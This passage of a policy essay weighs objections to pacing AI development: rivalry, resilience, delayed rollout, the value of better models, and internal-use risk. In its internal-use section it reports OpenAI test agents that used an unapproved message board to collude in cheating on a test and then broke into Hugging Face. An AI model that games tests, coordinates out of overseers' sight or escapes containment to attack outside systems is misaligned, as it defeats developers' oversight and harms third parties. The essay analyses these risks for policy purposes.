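A country that stops while its rival continues will eventually lose its technical lead. If Ding is right that adoption matters most, the loss is tolerable for a while, since the country's firms can keep spreading the models they have. It would be much more serious if automated AI research let the rival turn a short lead into a lasting one. But haste would also be more dangerous then, because researchers would have less time to check each model before it helped to build the next. The risk of losing the lead is a stronger objection to a long unilateral moratorium than to IFP's plan, which leaves most AI development alone.

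### Resilience as an alternative

Other critics think the debate about speed focuses on the wrong part of the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how quickly AI affects society. They want to reform institutions and invest much more in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Repairing software faster and keeping a way to run essential services without AI are forms of resilience.

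Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to treating slower progress at the frontier as the main defence, or to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient without sacrificing their purpose.

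Their view supports part of the case for pacing. If a new drug will spend years in trials anyway, a six-week delay to the model that helps discover it hardly matters. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on restricting models.

Resilience delays no release and is useful no matter which country builds the best AI. But it is slow to build where there are too few people to do the work, as with the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and a pause of a few months would not by itself change that. IFP combines the two approaches by recommending cybersecurity and biosecurity measures alongside its plan for pacing.

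### Fast development with cautious rollout

An essay in Foreign Affairs on the "AI trilemma" argues that a country weakens its national security if it develops AI fast but rolls it out cautiously. This objection applies more to late release than to pacing development. A country that trains a powerful model quickly takes on the dangers of building it, including the chance that spies will steal the weights. If its own companies and defenders then have to wait to use it, a rival with a stolen or comparable model could be the first to deploy it widely.

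How much a country loses this way depends on the restriction. A two-week test leaves the rival little time, and gated access can give defenders a model early while ordinary firms use a safer version. The objection is much stronger against a restriction that lasts for years or excludes most defenders.

IFP's plan would slow the riskiest development and speed up the use of existing models, which is roughly the opposite of what the objection describes. But the objection would also apply to this plan if companies slowed their public releases while continuing their internal research at full speed.

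### When the newest model is much more useful

The case for spreading existing models is weakest when a new one is far better. Suppose existing models bring a country $10 billion a month, and firms that use them could switch to the new one immediately. A three-month delay would cost $1.5 billion if the new model is 5 per cent more useful, and $30 billion if it is twice as useful.

A small technical improvement can also make a large difference in use. An accounting task might have ten steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes the task about 35 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 90 per cent of the time. A firm may have no use for the first model but buy the second, so a better model can increase adoption as well as usefulness.

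Mozilla's work on Firefox showed that Anthropic's Mythos was an improvement of this kind in cybersecurity. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. Older models were probably good enough for correspondence and bookkeeping in the meantime. A company with serious flaws in its software had much more to lose from the wait, so it mattered that some defenders got the model early.

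Gating works well when developers can separate the danger from most of the benefit. It does not help when both come from the same general ability, such as skill at carrying out long projects without supervision. The developer then has to weigh the model's benefit directly against its danger. Delaying a model that is twice as useful forgoes twice the benefit, but if the model is also twice as dangerous, the case for a delay is as strong as before.

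Pacing makes this comparison harder because nobody knows how useful a model will be until a developer has trained it. A review at a fixed date would let a government or company end a slowdown whose drawbacks were greater than expected.

### When the danger is inside the company

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it for research, programming and tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models internally when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat. This cheating led to the attack, which about 700 of the agents joined.

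Neither a later public release nor a 14-day wait like Anthropic's would have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's rule covers capabilities research, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Longer tests before launch might have increased the danger by giving agents more time in an environment that could not contain them. Better isolation and monitoring would have addressed the problem more directly.

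Anthropic judges in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that a model acting against its developers' wishes is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through internal use. The risk of misuse, however, grows with wider release, because more customers mean more potential attackers. Delaying release therefore protects much better against criminals than against a developer losing control of its own model.

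Some of Anthropic's November measures apply inside the company. It limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, and gave outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. Laws have been slower to cover internal use. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced that month would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved.

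Withholding a model can also concentrate power. IFP warns that if automated research widens the gap between a company's internal models and those it sells, the company could gain a large economic advantage or unusual abilities in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls this risk speculative. A government that delayed public releases without slowing internal research would widen that gap.

Limits on risky internal use do little direct harm to adoption, because hospitals and factories do not need a model to have access to its developer's test systems. The limits could delay later products, since developers use their own models to write software and design experiments. But a country that wants both wide deployment and caution has more reason to start with these limits than with long release delays for models that have already passed their tests.
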